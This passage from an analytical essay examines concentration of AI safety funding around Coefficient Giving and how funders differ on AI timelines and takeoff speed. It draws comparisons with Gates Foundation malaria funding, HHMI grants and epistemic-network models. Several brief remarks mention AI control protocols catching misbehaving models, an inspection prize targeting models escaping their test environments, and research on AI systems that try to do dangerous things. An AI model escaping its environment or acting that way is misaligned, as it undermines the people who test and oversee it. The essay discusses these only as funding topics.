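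Coefficient Giving has changed its view accordingly. In its September 2026 update, Oehlsen wrote that her own timelines had shortened, mainly because of rapid progress in AI's abilities, the rise of coding agents, AI companies' revenue growth and her daily use of AI. She remained uncertain, but thought that people who had taken short timelines seriously were "looking increasingly correct".

Every other funder can also see all of that evidence except her own use of AI, so they could now make a shared error in the opposite direction. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord thinks that people who work on AI risk already hedge strongly against transformative AI arriving early, and may even have bet on it. His own median is 2038, with an 80% range from three years to 100. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts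 at virtually all cognitive tasks, but even he leaves at least a 10% chance that it arrives after 2050. If the field prepared only for the next three years, it would be unready for most of the timelines that either of them considers possible.

### Why takeoff is harder to score

Forecasts of takeoff speed are much harder to score than forecasts of timelines, because the takeoff period has not ended and may not have begun. Davidson's three-year takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. That figure could overstate what AI can automate, because assisting with a task isn't automating it, or understate it, because people are slow to adopt tools that already work. So AI might have passed Davidson's starting point last year, or still be years away.

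AI 2027, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, includes a fast takeoff. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as quickly as the scenario described, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. But the estimate covers only the years before the scenario's takeoff. Someone who expects AI research to hit a bottleneck at human level could accept every forecast that has come true so far and still expect takeoff to last a decade.

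The most relevant early evidence is how much AI already speeds up its own development. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median estimate that AI makes coding twice as fast. It also cites a study by the research group METR with results as low as 1.04 times, and an internal survey at Anthropic that averaged four times. Kokotajlo estimates that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months. If so, the time until coding is five times as fast depends heavily on which figure is right for today:

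| Coding speed today | Time until five times normal speed |
|---|---|
| 1.04 times normal | 33 months |
| 2 times normal | 10 months |
| 4 times normal | 2 months |

Faster coding is also only part of AI research, and researchers may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. By August, AI systems had solved every problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, but none was close to organizing a wedding for 100 guests. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she estimated that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She thought an intelligence explosion could happen that year, but she didn't think the faster progress should automatically make her consider one more likely. One reason was that she had picked tasks that were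 easy to specify, which are also easier for AI.

### Whether late forecasts meant late grants

Yudkowsky doubts that Open Philanthropy based its grants on earlier dates than its published forecasts gave. In late 2025 he argued that a median forecast of 30 years or more, and a low estimate of the risk of ruin, had been "in control of funding" before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. He recalled staff telling him that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the view that would decide whether MIRI, the institute he co-founded, got money. He invited people with inside knowledge to prove him wrong.

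One commenter had the impression that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios with timelines shorter than 30 years and a risk above 10%, partly because many staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios. Another, who had helped to build Davidson's model, said that the basic argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021, a year before ChatGPT could have influenced it. In 2017, a third had asked eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their timelines. Their median estimates ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the median of the group was 2034.

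These recollections, like Yudkowsky's, come from people with a stake in the answer. Open Philanthropy never published a breakdown of its grants by timeline, so outsiders can't settle the matter. But both accounts could be true. A commenter remembered a private event in 2018 where two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, for fear of drawing others into AI development. If grantmakers kept their earlier dates private while the organization published a report with a median in the 2050s, applicants trying to guess the funder's views would have prepared for a later date than the grantmakers expected.

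### The late move into technical safety

Coefficient Giving says it was slow to act on the rising returns to technical safety work, some of which AISTOF was already funding. If beliefs about takeoff had caused the delay, it would be the best available example of the problem that critics of funder concentration describe.

The people who ran the portfolio give more ordinary reasons. Cotra told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that everyone who had worked on Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants had left by the time she took over in late 2023, some of them for the FTX Foundation. Karnofsky, her manager, left around the same time, and the remaining leaders knew less about AI. She had trouble hiring and delegating.

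Before funding a line of research, Cotra also wanted to understand why it should work, which took longer than backing promising researchers. Her main project was a call for tests of AI agents, which led to $25 million in grants. She conceded that a sceptic could say she might have given away twice as much, across ten areas, with far less effort. In September 2024, tired and feeling isolated, she began a four-month sabbatical.

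Favaloro, who was setting up a new technical team at Open Philanthropy, also blamed a shortage of grantmakers. He added that when the organization looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. That could mean the gap was smaller than it appeared, or that researchers had stopped proposing projects to a funder that had almost nobody to read them.

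Cotra's own beliefs are further evidence that forecasts don't explain the portfolio's slow growth. She had already brought her median forecast forward to 2040 when she took over, and she funded tests of AI agents because she wanted early warning if they improved quickly. Consistent with this, Coefficient Giving says it was slow to act on a view, not slow to form one.

Beliefs may still have mattered indirectly. Leaders who expected transformative AI within five years might have treated an empty technical team as an emergency, and Berger has since admitted that people with shorter timelines predicted better than he did. But that would be an error about timelines, and none of these accounts mentions takeoff speed.

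The episode therefore provides little evidence about whether a second funder would correct a mistaken view of takeoff. It is better evidence that a second funder is useful when the first is short of staff, provided the second hires from elsewhere. The FTX Foundation recruited some of the people whose departure left Open Philanthropy's portfolio without a leader, and then collapsed. Cotra made about 50 emergency grants in six weeks to people the collapse had left without funding.

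AISTOF could fill only part of the gap. Its estimated giving in 2025 was about a seventh of that year's increase in Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants. No one has published a comparison of what AISTOF's early grants and the later, larger grants achieved, so the harm caused by the delay is unknown.

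## Dominant funders in other research fields

Few AI safety grants have produced a measurable result, so nobody can tell whether the field would have done better with several large funders. Medical research offers better evidence because it has also had dominant funders, and trials eventually show which treatments work.

### The Kochi memo

In the 1990s, spending on malaria research averaged $84 million a year. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation then spent about $1.2 billion on it between 2000 and early 2008, according to The Pharma Letter's *Dispute over Gates Foundation control of malaria drug R&D* (2008).

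In February 2008 the *New York Times* reported on a memo in which Arata Kochi, the malaria chief of the World Health Organization (WHO), warned the WHO's director general that the Gates Foundation's dominance risked stifling the diversity of views among scientists. He wrote that many leading malaria researchers were "locked up in a 'cartel'" because their funding was linked, and that each had "a vested interest to safeguard the work of the others". The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation* (2008) reported that Kochi also feared the foundation could take over the WHO's policymaking role and weaken peer review. *Lessons Learned From Successful Papanicolaou Cytology Cervical Cancer Prevention* quotes the memo and accuses Gates-funded cervical cancer researchers of a similar bias.

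Fierce Biotech reported in *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?* that the foundation rejected the charge. The WHO said Kochi's views were not those of the whole organization, as a bioethics blogger noted in *Science: money = influence* (2008).

Kochi wasn't neutral. He thought the money would do more good if spent on mosquito nets, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (2008). He had also just told the press that child deaths had fallen by 50–60% in Zambia, Ethiopia and Rwanda. The figures came from a dubious report, and Bill and Melinda Gates later repeated them, according to a blog post quoted in GiveWell's *Malaria “success story” questioned* (2009). The funder therefore made the same mistake as its best-known critic by relying on his numbers.

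The foundation's money seems to have added to other malaria funding rather than replaced it. Crosscut's *'The Lancet' critique of the Gates Foundation* (2009) reports that spending on malaria research had tripled, which implies about $250 million a year. If the foundation spread its $1.2 billion evenly over eight years, it supplied $150 million a year, or roughly 60% of the total. That share would be slightly larger than Coefficient Giving's estimated share of AI safety philanthropy in 2026. Other funders would have supplied about $100 million a year, slightly more than the whole field had received in the 1990s. A scientist who disagreed with the foundation could still look for money elsewhere, though more scientists may have been competing for it.

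The foundation did change what the field worked on. In 2007 it adopted the goal of eradicating malaria, although hardly any experts expected the disease to disappear within the next few decades. KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation’s Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research* reports that researchers responded by looking for a vaccine that would stop mosquitoes from spreading the disease, and by giving more attention to the form of malaria common in Asia and South America. The foundation also funded the scientists drawing up a research plan for eradication. This closely parallels takeoff assumptions in AI safety, since one funder's debatable belief about the future changed which projects looked worthwhile.

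### The dispute over treating infants

When the memo became public, the WHO's malaria department was in a dispute with Gates-funded researchers who wanted infants to receive an antimalarial drug at their routine vaccinations, whether or not they were ill. D'Souza and Parkhurst (2018), in *When “Good Evidence” Is Not Enough*, reconstructed the dispute from documents and 29 interviews with people from the foundation, the research groups and the WHO.

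In a 2001 trial in Tanzania, the treatment reduced malaria episodes by 59%. In 2003 the researchers formed a consortium with Gates Foundation money and planned to have enough evidence for a WHO recommendation by the end of 2005. WHO advisers endorsed the treatment in October 2006, but new trials soon reported severe adverse reactions, and a year later the advisers withdrew their endorsement until they had more data. The foundation commissioned a separate review from the US Institute of Medicine, which concluded in July 2008 that the treatment deserved further investment. The WHO's advisers accepted it in April 2009. Across all the trials, it prevented about 30% of malaria episodes.

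The interviews support part of Kochi's complaint, since some interviewees thought the foundation's review had undermined the WHO. But interviewees also suggested that the review didn't affect the WHO's decision. Members of the consortium disagreed about whether scientists should campaign for a treatment they were testing, so they weren't wholly united. D'Souza and Parkhurst didn't test Kochi's most serious charge, that scientists were protecting one another's work.

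The foundation also funded trials of a similar treatment, in which children under five took antimalarial drugs once a month during the malaria season. The WHO recommended that treatment in 2012 with little conflict. The trials had given more consistent results, with a combined protection rate of 75%, and the researchers hadn't committed to a date for a recommendation. By then the WHO had also reformed its advisory committees. The foundation funded both sets of trials, so its dominance can't by itself explain why one process went badly.

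### Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

Research on biomedical grants shows what a smaller funder with different rules can add. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had a budget of $28.4 billion in 2007, about 40 times what the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit, spends in a year. A typical NIH grant funds a specified project for three to five years. The Hughes Institute supports a scientist for about five years, usually renews the appointment at least once, and lets the scientist change direction. It is lenient at first, ending 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remaining ones at the second.

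In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who depended mainly on the NIH. They dropped scientists with no close counterpart in the other group and gave more weight to prize winners who had resembled the Hughes investigators before the appointments. They then compared how much each group's output changed.

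By the study's preferred estimate, a Hughes appointment increased a scientist's number of papers by 39% and their number of papers among the most-cited 1% by 97%. Hughes investigators also changed topics more often and had 35% more flops, meaning papers with a lower citation ranking than anything they had published before their appointment. When they applied for NIH grants, reviewers scored their proposals worse than the prize winners' proposals. The Hughes investigators may have put less effort into those applications, or the two funders may have valued different kinds of work.

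The Institute may have been good at finding scientists who would have done just as well without it. Its investigators also had generous budgets and didn't publish more papers per dollar. The comparison is between two types of grant, not between fields with one funder and fields with two. In principle, a single large funder could offer both.

The two groups' output began to diverge only four to five years after the appointments, so the benefits of similar AI safety grants could come too late if timelines are short and takeoff is fast.

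### Large grants and small ones

Most research on funding concentration is about whether a few scientists should get large grants or many should get small ones, not how many funders a field needs. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, screened 3,567 search results and reviewed 92 papers. Nineteen of these studied how grant size related to scientific results. In 17 of the 19, larger grants had no benefit or a negative effect, or their benefits levelled off or diminished above some threshold.

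The threshold varied widely. At one NIH institute, output fell in laboratories that received more than about $750,000, while at another, returns began to diminish only above about $4.5 million per grant. Most of the studies measured success by counting papers or citations, and the evidence comes mainly from North American biomedicine. This evidence is a poor guide to a grant as large as Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Resolution. Centres of excellence are a closer comparison, but their results are mixed. A Japanese programme that funded such centres increased research output in four of eight fields, and a Scandinavian study found that already successful groups gained less than others.

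Two studies in the review come closer to testing how many funders are best. Gök, Rigby and Shapira found that papers acknowledging a greater variety of funders received more citations, while Yan, Wu and Song found that the number of funding sources was a weak predictor of citations. Good projects may attract more funders, so even the positive result doesn't show that variety improved the research.

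Adding funders doesn't necessarily spread the money more widely. Aagaard and colleagues warn that funders with similar criteria can unintentionally concentrate money on the same people, especially if they don't know what others have granted. In *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics*, Madsen and Aagaard (2020) found that Danish grants went disproportionately to a small elite and a narrow set of topics. They suggest that the funders' overlapping priorities and lack of coordination were partly responsible. In the variance formula, these funders would have a low Herfindahl index but highly correlated errors.

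### Kitcher's division of cognitive labour

Philosophers of science have studied how a community should divide its researchers between rival theories. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) begins with phlogiston, a substance that 18th-century chemists thought burning materials released. *Research motivations and the division of cognitive labor* quotes a passage in which Kitcher imagines that an experiment at noon on 23 April 1787 lowered the theory's degree of support from 0.51 to 0.49. If every chemist followed the evidence, they would all change sides as soon as they heard, and nobody would keep working on a theory almost as well supported as its rival.

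Suppose ten researchers can work on either of two theories, which have a 60% and a 40% chance of being right. Each researcher working on the correct theory has an independent 30% chance of proving it. If all ten choose the likelier theory, the chance that someone succeeds is 58%. If six work on the likelier theory and four on the other, the chance rises to 83%.

Kitcher argued that ambition can lead scientists to divide their work in much this way. If everyone working on the successful theory is equally likely to get the credit, a researcher may do better by joining the less crowded theory. In this example, if researchers cared only about credit, seven would end up working on the favourite and three on its rival, for an 81% chance of success.

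The model's result depends on the unrealistic assumption that researchers know what everyone else is working on and how likely each approach is to succeed with a given number of people. Weisberg's *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes work with Ryan Muldoon which found that slightly weakening two key assumptions made the model behave very differently. The claim that dividing the work is beneficial is better supported than the claim that self-interest will divide it well. Viola's *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (2015) argues that institutions, and not only an invisible hand, affect how scientists divide their efforts.

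A dominant funder is one such institution. It can weaken the incentive Kitcher described, because researchers gain little from switching to the less crowded theory if the only funder won't pay for work on it. But the funder can also divide the researchers between the theories directly. Suppose it wrongly gives the favourite theory a 90% chance of being right. By its own estimate, it should still assign two of the ten researchers to the rival, and the true chance of success would be 77%. Kitcher's model therefore supports having several funders only if a single funder would assign everyone to the theory it thinks most likely.

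### Zollman's result on communication

In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) found that scientists can be more reliable as a group when they know less about one another's results. In the simulations, each scientist chooses between an old treatment, which they know succeeds 50% of the time, and a new one. The new treatment succeeds 50.1% of the time, but the scientists know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, each scientist runs 1,000 trials of the treatment they think is better, shares the results with their contacts and updates their beliefs.

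If a run of unlucky results convinces every scientist that the new treatment is worse, they all stop testing it and never discover their mistake. This is more likely when everyone sees every result. In a sparser network, a few scientists may miss the misleading results and keep testing the new treatment, though the group then takes longer to agree.

Zollman later used stomach ulcers as a real example. A 1954 study convinced researchers that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach, so they blamed ulcers on acid until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall's work in the 1980s.

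*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) repeated the simulations under a wider range of assumptions, at least 10,000 times for each set. With six scientists, the sparse network's advantage was only about two percentage points when the new treatment succeeded 51% of the time, and effectively disappeared at 53%. Limited communication helped only when there were few researchers, little data and small differences between the theories. But the paper supported Zollman's broader conclusion that a community does better if its members hold different beliefs for a while, and recommended finding other ways to maintain that diversity. In other simulations, stubbornness or mild bias towards one's own view had the same benefit, but too much of either left the group permanently divided.

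Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes an experiment in which participants who knew one another's answers tended to explore too few possibilities. Groups that saw the answers only every third round struck the best balance between exploring and copying. This suggests a compromise for AI safety funders, who could study takeoff independently for most of the year and then compare conclusions.

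Few groups study takeoff and they have little data, which are the conditions that made limited communication useful. But Zollman's scientists can keep running tests until they learn the truth, whereas takeoff will happen at most once. If funders agree on a takeoff speed beforehand and are wrong, they may have no time to change their grants. To guard against this, some funders would have to keep preparing for the less popular speed until takeoff happens.

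### Less feedback and less public money

In the malaria dispute, new trial results led the WHO's advisers to withdraw a recommendation within a year, even though the dominant funder was impatient for a decision. AI safety gets less correction from evidence. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that some dangers may appear only in the future, which limits useful feedback on strategies. Researchers can test whether a control protocol catches a misbehaving model today, but they can't test whether the field's grants would be adequate in a six-month takeoff. A shared error about takeoff could therefore last much longer than a shared error about a malaria drug, which strengthens the case for independent funders.

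The lack of feedback also makes independent funders less useful in some ways. A new funder with better judgement couldn't easily prove it, so donors wouldn't know whom to follow. Funders would also find it harder to tell when to stop funding a mistaken approach. For takeoff, the danger of a lasting shared error probably matters more than these drawbacks, because funders with different assumptions can hedge against that error even if nobody knows beforehand which of them is right.

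The shortage of government money makes a private funder's mistakes more serious too. If the Hughes Institute rejects a US biologist, they can still apply to the much larger NIH, but an AI safety group that Coefficient Giving rejects has fewer alternatives. But for the same reason, Coefficient Giving's money is harder to replace, so discouraging it from giving would do more damage than discouraging a private funder in a field with a large public budget.

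Public funders can also share a mistaken view. In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Its reviewers advised him to drop one, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it would almost certainly fail. The NIH funded the application anyway. Capecchi put most of his effort into that project, and it earned him a share of the 2007 Nobel Prize in medicine. He could do this without a second funder because he was free to ignore the reviewers' advice.

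Governments also helped malaria research by supporting the WHO, which could judge Gates-funded work without needing the foundation's approval. Many of D'Souza and Parkhurst's interviewees thought the WHO had compromised that independence by joining the consortium whose evidence it would later assess. AI safety has no close equivalent of the WHO's malaria committees. A committee set up to assess how well the field had prepared for different takeoff speeds would need a funder other than Coefficient Giving.

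## Private donors outside the AI companies

Several private funders could afford such a committee, or other work that Coefficient Giving turns down. By Manifund's November estimates, philanthropists other than Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation will give about $600 million to AI safety in 2026, roughly a third of the field's total. Manifund observed in July that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors.

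A funder is more likely to protect the field from Coefficient Giving's mistakes if it has its own money, staff and sources of advice. Separate money helps if Moskovitz loses his fortune or stops wanting to fund the field. Separate staff and advisers make it more likely that a funder will reach a different conclusion about takeoff. But a funder with all three could still choose the same projects, so it also matters whether it has a record of funding work that Coefficient Giving declined.

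### Jaan Tallinn's money

*He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) reported that Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main donor, kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency. His giving has depended on its price. For 2024, he had promised to give 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. That price was $2,100, which made his commitment $42 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports that he funded $51 million of grants, more than he had promised.

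Tallinn and Moskovitz were also among Anthropic's first investors. In an online discussion before the company went public, Tallinn defended investing in AI companies and spending the proceeds on AI safety, a policy he thought Moskovitz broadly shared. He argued that prominent AI founders could easily raise money elsewhere, that his giving grows with his wealth, and that the world needs his giving more if AI advances quickly.

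This policy is a partial hedge against rapid progress, because AI shares should be worth most when safety work is most urgent. But Tallinn conceded that it works less well if timelines are very short, because shares in private companies are hard to sell. A fast takeoff could also leave too little time to distribute money, even if it started decades from now. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expects a normal grant round to take six to eight months, so a six-month takeoff could end before a round that started on the same day was finished. SFF's speculation grants usually arrive within a month of approval, but they are typically no larger than $400,000.

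The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) reports that its grant rounds grew from $2 million in 2019 to $42 million in 2023. They fell to $24 million in 2024, when SFF also started an Initiative Committee that makes grants without waiting for applications. The committee's listed grants for that year add up to about $17 million, including $4 million for Mila, a Canadian AI institute.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expects its 2026 main round to distribute nearly twice as much as the 2025 round, but Tallinn's contribution stayed at about $34 million. Nearly all of the increase comes from $29 million from Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient Giving, though SFF's recommenders still evaluated the projects.

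### Tallinn's priorities

Tallinn publishes a list of his funding priorities. Many would restrict AI through certificates for data centres, speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, committees with a veto, and off-switches. He also wants to fund constructive uses of AI, such as healthcare and tools that assist human intelligence, as well as safety specifications and controls built into hardware. SFF's recommenders consider these priorities but can support other work.

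One critic told Tallinn that most of the restrictions would put little pressure on AI companies, because the restrictions were complicated and the companies would find loopholes. The critic suggested instead funding coalitions that oppose new data centres. Tallinn replied that his list was more than a year old and badly needed an update, and forwarded the criticism to the people drafting one.

Tallinn is also helping to fund a prize, announced by an organization that supports SFF, for starting a system in which AI companies help inspect one another under independent supervision. Before a company releases a model, the inspections would look for security risks, such as the model escaping from its test environment. The prize is $5–20 million. Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million, and another $5 million if other funders put in $10 million.

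These priorities differ in emphasis from those of Coefficient Giving, which says it has no single theory of how to make AI go well. But we can't infer from them how long Tallinn expects takeoff to last. A donor who expects a six-month takeoff might want an off-switch because nobody would have time to design one later, but so might a donor who expects six years and thinks governments would have time to agree on one. A donor can also support speed limits, which are meant to change how long takeoff lasts, without predicting how long it would last otherwise. SFF's grant announcements don't include an expected takeoff speed either.

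### The AI Futures Project

SFF's support for the AI Futures Project looks like the clearest case of a counterweight funder backing a particular view of takeoff. The project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It also runs tabletop exercises of about four hours in which 8 to 14 people play roles such as the US president or the head of the leading AI company.

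AI Futures Project (2025) reported in September 2025 that it had received $1.44 million from SFF and $3.05 million from private donors. SFF's own figure is $2.035 million, which also includes $95,000 that the project had already received as a speculation grant and $500,000 that SFF would pay only if other donors matched it. SFF also recommended $505,000 in 2024 and $1.305 million in 2026.

The 2025 recommendation was the largest that the Survival and Flourishing Fund published that year. Main Track recommenders supplied $1.53 million of it, about a tenth of all the money they directed. The Freedom Track added $361,000, and the Fairness Track added nothing. The remaining $144,000 came from the average of all twelve recommenders.

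But people can fund the project without sharing its view of takeoff. Neel Nanda, one of Manifund's regrantors, made a small donation although he called the scenario "substantially faster than I predict". He found it plausible enough to be useful, and it made him think harder about whether an AI system would try to align its successor. The project described a donation as a bet on its team, and it was considering a new ending with longer timelines to show that it wasn't confident AGI would arrive by 2027. SFF's grants are therefore weak evidence that its recommenders expect a fast takeoff, and even weaker evidence that Tallinn does, because he delegated the evaluation to them.

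The project's account of its 2025 funding doesn't mention Open Philanthropy or name the private donors, who gave about two-thirds of the money, so it doesn't show whether the largest funder supported the project, rejected it or never considered it. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, had predicted that both Open Philanthropy and SFF would fund it well. Without evidence of a rejection, the project can't count as a case of SFF funding what the largest funder declined.

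### How much the grantees overlap

Tallinn and Moskovitz both gave through the 2026 Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round, which allows an unusual comparison between them. Of the 115 grants SFF lists, both men contributed to 70, and Tallinn alone paid for the other 45, which took about $15 million of his $34 million. The table shows six of the grants in thousands of dollars, including pledges that depend on matching donations.

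| Grantee | Tallinn | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 1,305 | 0 |
| METR | 2,201 | 0 |
| PauseAI Global | 1,017 | 480 |
| Palisade Research | 482 | 1,360 |
| Epoch AI | 104 | 542 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 671 | 3,011 |

Moskovitz gave nothing to the AI Futures Project in this round, possibly because he disliked its work, but he gave nothing to METR either. A commenter had urged Coefficient Giving to give more to five organizations, including METR, and then learned that it had already funded almost all of them. Moskovitz may have had less reason to support groups that already had enough of his money. He also gave $480,000 to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, so he doesn't fund only groups that AI companies would find comfortable.

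Comparing SFF's grantees with Coefficient Giving's is harder. Epoch AI, FAR.AI and MATS have received money from both funders since 2024. Coefficient Giving also supports Redwood, BlueDot and Resolution, which don't appear in SFF's lists for 2024 to 2026. These examples show that the lists overlap, but they are too few to estimate by how much. An automated comparison could also go wrong, because many small groups receive money through another charity. In 2024, for example, SFF's grant to Epoch AI went to Rethink Priorities, and its grant to the AI Futures Project went to Epistea.

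A count of shared grantees would also give small grants too much weight. SFF recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI in 2025, about 3% of the more than $30 million reported in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Of the $919,000, $719,000 depended on matching donations. Tallinn explained that SFF introduced these matching pledges in 2025 because applicants were competing fiercely for its money and he wanted to help them raise more elsewhere. The pledges made up about $9.7 million of that year's $34.3 million. They should make grantees' income more varied, but they also make more than a quarter of Tallinn's money depend on whether other donors give to the same projects.

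### Longview and Macroscopic

Longview Philanthropy, which Manifund expects to give $200 million in 2026, has about 25 staff, around half of whom work on AI safety. Most of the money comes from the donors it advises, and it looks for people who can give at least $1 million a year. One of its own funds, the Emerging Challenges Fund, accepts donations from anyone and raised $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025. Longview's grantmakers decide how to spend the fund's money, so its donors add very little independent judgement.

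Longview has financial links to several other funders. SFF lists $1.2 million from Tallinn for Longview in 2024, and Coefficient Giving introduces donors to its pooled funds. The two advisers can also recommend the same projects. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) reports that both had evaluated and endorsed Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligence, and were recommending it to their donors. For a donor who consulted both, the second endorsement was useful evidence if the evaluations were independent, but much less useful if they relied on the same arguments about AI progress.

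Macroscopic, formerly the Center for Emerging Risk Research and then Polaris Ventures, plans to give up to $100 million in 2026. Its staff of only about eight find most projects themselves, make grants of between $100,000 and $15 million, and don't answer most unsolicited proposals. Macroscopic also invests for profit and isn't seeking donations. Its public profile doesn't include the original source of its money. Jonas Vollmer, one of its four founders, is chief operating officer of the AI Futures Project. That connects Macroscopic to people who take a fast takeoff seriously, but it doesn't establish what its current grantmakers expect.

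Neither funder's public profile gives an expected takeoff speed or a date for transformative AI. Longview's interest in emerging technology and Macroscopic's interest in cooperation between AI systems fit both a fast and a slow takeoff, so their grants can't show what either funder expects.

### AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences and the newcomers

AISTOF, which JueYan Zhang founded, has raised about $30 million from several donors over three years, but it hasn't reported how much it has spent. Its quick decisions would be an advantage in a fast takeoff, but a funder can also value speed because larger funders are slow. Coefficient Giving refers people to AISTOF, so some of its donors may come through those referrals.

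Schmidt Sciences differs most from the others. Its founder, Eric Schmidt, made his fortune as chief executive of Google. The foundation launched a $10 million programme on the science of AI safety, while its wider AI programme concentrates on beneficial uses and on making AI more capable. Its staff may therefore judge projects by different standards, but they don't necessarily forecast takeoff differently. The public profiles of AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences contain no takeoff forecasts.

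Schmidt Sciences has also pooled money with Tallinn and with AI companies. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists both as supporters of the AI Safety Fund, a research fund of over $10 million, alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. FAR.AI has received money from this fund, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and Coefficient Giving. These sources overlap more than a list of FAR.AI's supporters suggests, because Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn both support the fund and Tallinn is also SFF's main donor.

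New private donors are still scarce. The GTR AI Safety Fund opened only in September 2026 and has little track record. Lightcone Commons is a new organization, but most of its first-round money came from Tallinn, Moskovitz and two existing funds. The Astralis Foundation joined Manifund's list only after July. It refuses money from the major AI companies and their staff, which makes its income more separate than most, but that policy doesn't show who advises its donors.

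### Four tests of independence

The table applies the four tests to the five established funders. Every judgement is about independence from Coefficient Giving.

| Funder | Separate money | Separate staff | Separate advice | Funded what Coefficient Giving declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFF | Partly, since Moskovitz gave 46% of the 2026 main round | Yes | Mostly | Probably, but no confirmed case |
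| Longview | Mostly, though Coefficient Giving refers some donors | Yes | Partly | No public evidence |
| Macroscopic | Apparently | Yes | Unknown | No public evidence |
| AISTOF | Partly, since Coefficient Giving refers some donors | Yes | Unknown | Funded technical safety while Coefficient Giving was slow to expand |
| Schmidt Sciences | Yes | Yes | Probably | No public evidence |

All five employ their own people, so this test doesn't distinguish between them. Advice is harder to assess because donors rarely disclose whom they consult. SFF scores fairly well because its recommenders change and include critics of Coefficient Giving's approach. Two of the four named Main Track recommenders in 2025, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, lead MIRI. MIRI's co-founder Yudkowsky has accused Open Philanthropy of relying on AI timelines that were too long. Donors can also have several advisers at once.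 Open Philanthropy noted that the other philanthropists it advised usually had at least one other adviser.

Few funders publish their rejections, so the last test is the hardest to apply. SFF has supported the kinds of work that Todd identified as difficult for Good Ventures to fund. It recommended $777,000 in 2025 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, and in 2026 it supported Non-Trivial, which runs programmes for teenagers. This support doesn't prove that Coefficient Giving turned either group down. In 2026 Moskovitz himself supplied $785,000 of the think tank's $1.04 million and $94,000 of Non-Trivial's $315,000. SFF may therefore be giving him a way to support such work without relying on Coefficient Giving's staff, and may no longer be funding work that he avoids.

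SFF also has too little money to offset a large mistake. Tallinn's $34 million for its main round, his $10 million for Lightcone Commons and the first $5 million of the inspection prize add up to less than 3% of Manifund's estimate for the field in 2026. If Coefficient Giving put 70% of its $1 billion into preparing for one takeoff speed and 30% into another, and Tallinn put all $49 million into the second, the second's share of their combined spending would rise only from 30% to 33%. Longview's $200 million could instead raise that share from 30% to 42%, but only if all its clients backed a view of takeoff that Coefficient Giving considered less likely.

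A funder could pass all four tests and still make the same assumptions about takeoff as Coefficient Giving. A donor choosing between Longview and Coefficient Giving could ask each separately how long it expects takeoff to last and which of its recommended grants would be useless if that estimate were wrong. If the answers matched, splitting the money between the two would do little to protect the field from a shared error about takeoff.

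## Government grant programmes

Public programmes could protect AI safety research from a mistake that private funders share, because tax money doesn't depend on one donor's fortune or beliefs, but so far these programmes are small. The four main programmes with published totals add up to about $133 million since 2023, or 7% of what Manifund expects philanthropists to give in 2026 alone. Britain runs three of them, and the US National Science Foundation ran the fourth.

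### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. The project funds research on how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and universities, nonprofits and companies outside Britain can apply.

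The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first round, which drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team ability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The 60 winning projects, about one in 13 of the original applications, share £27 million, an average of £450,000 each. The UK government says they came from eight countries.

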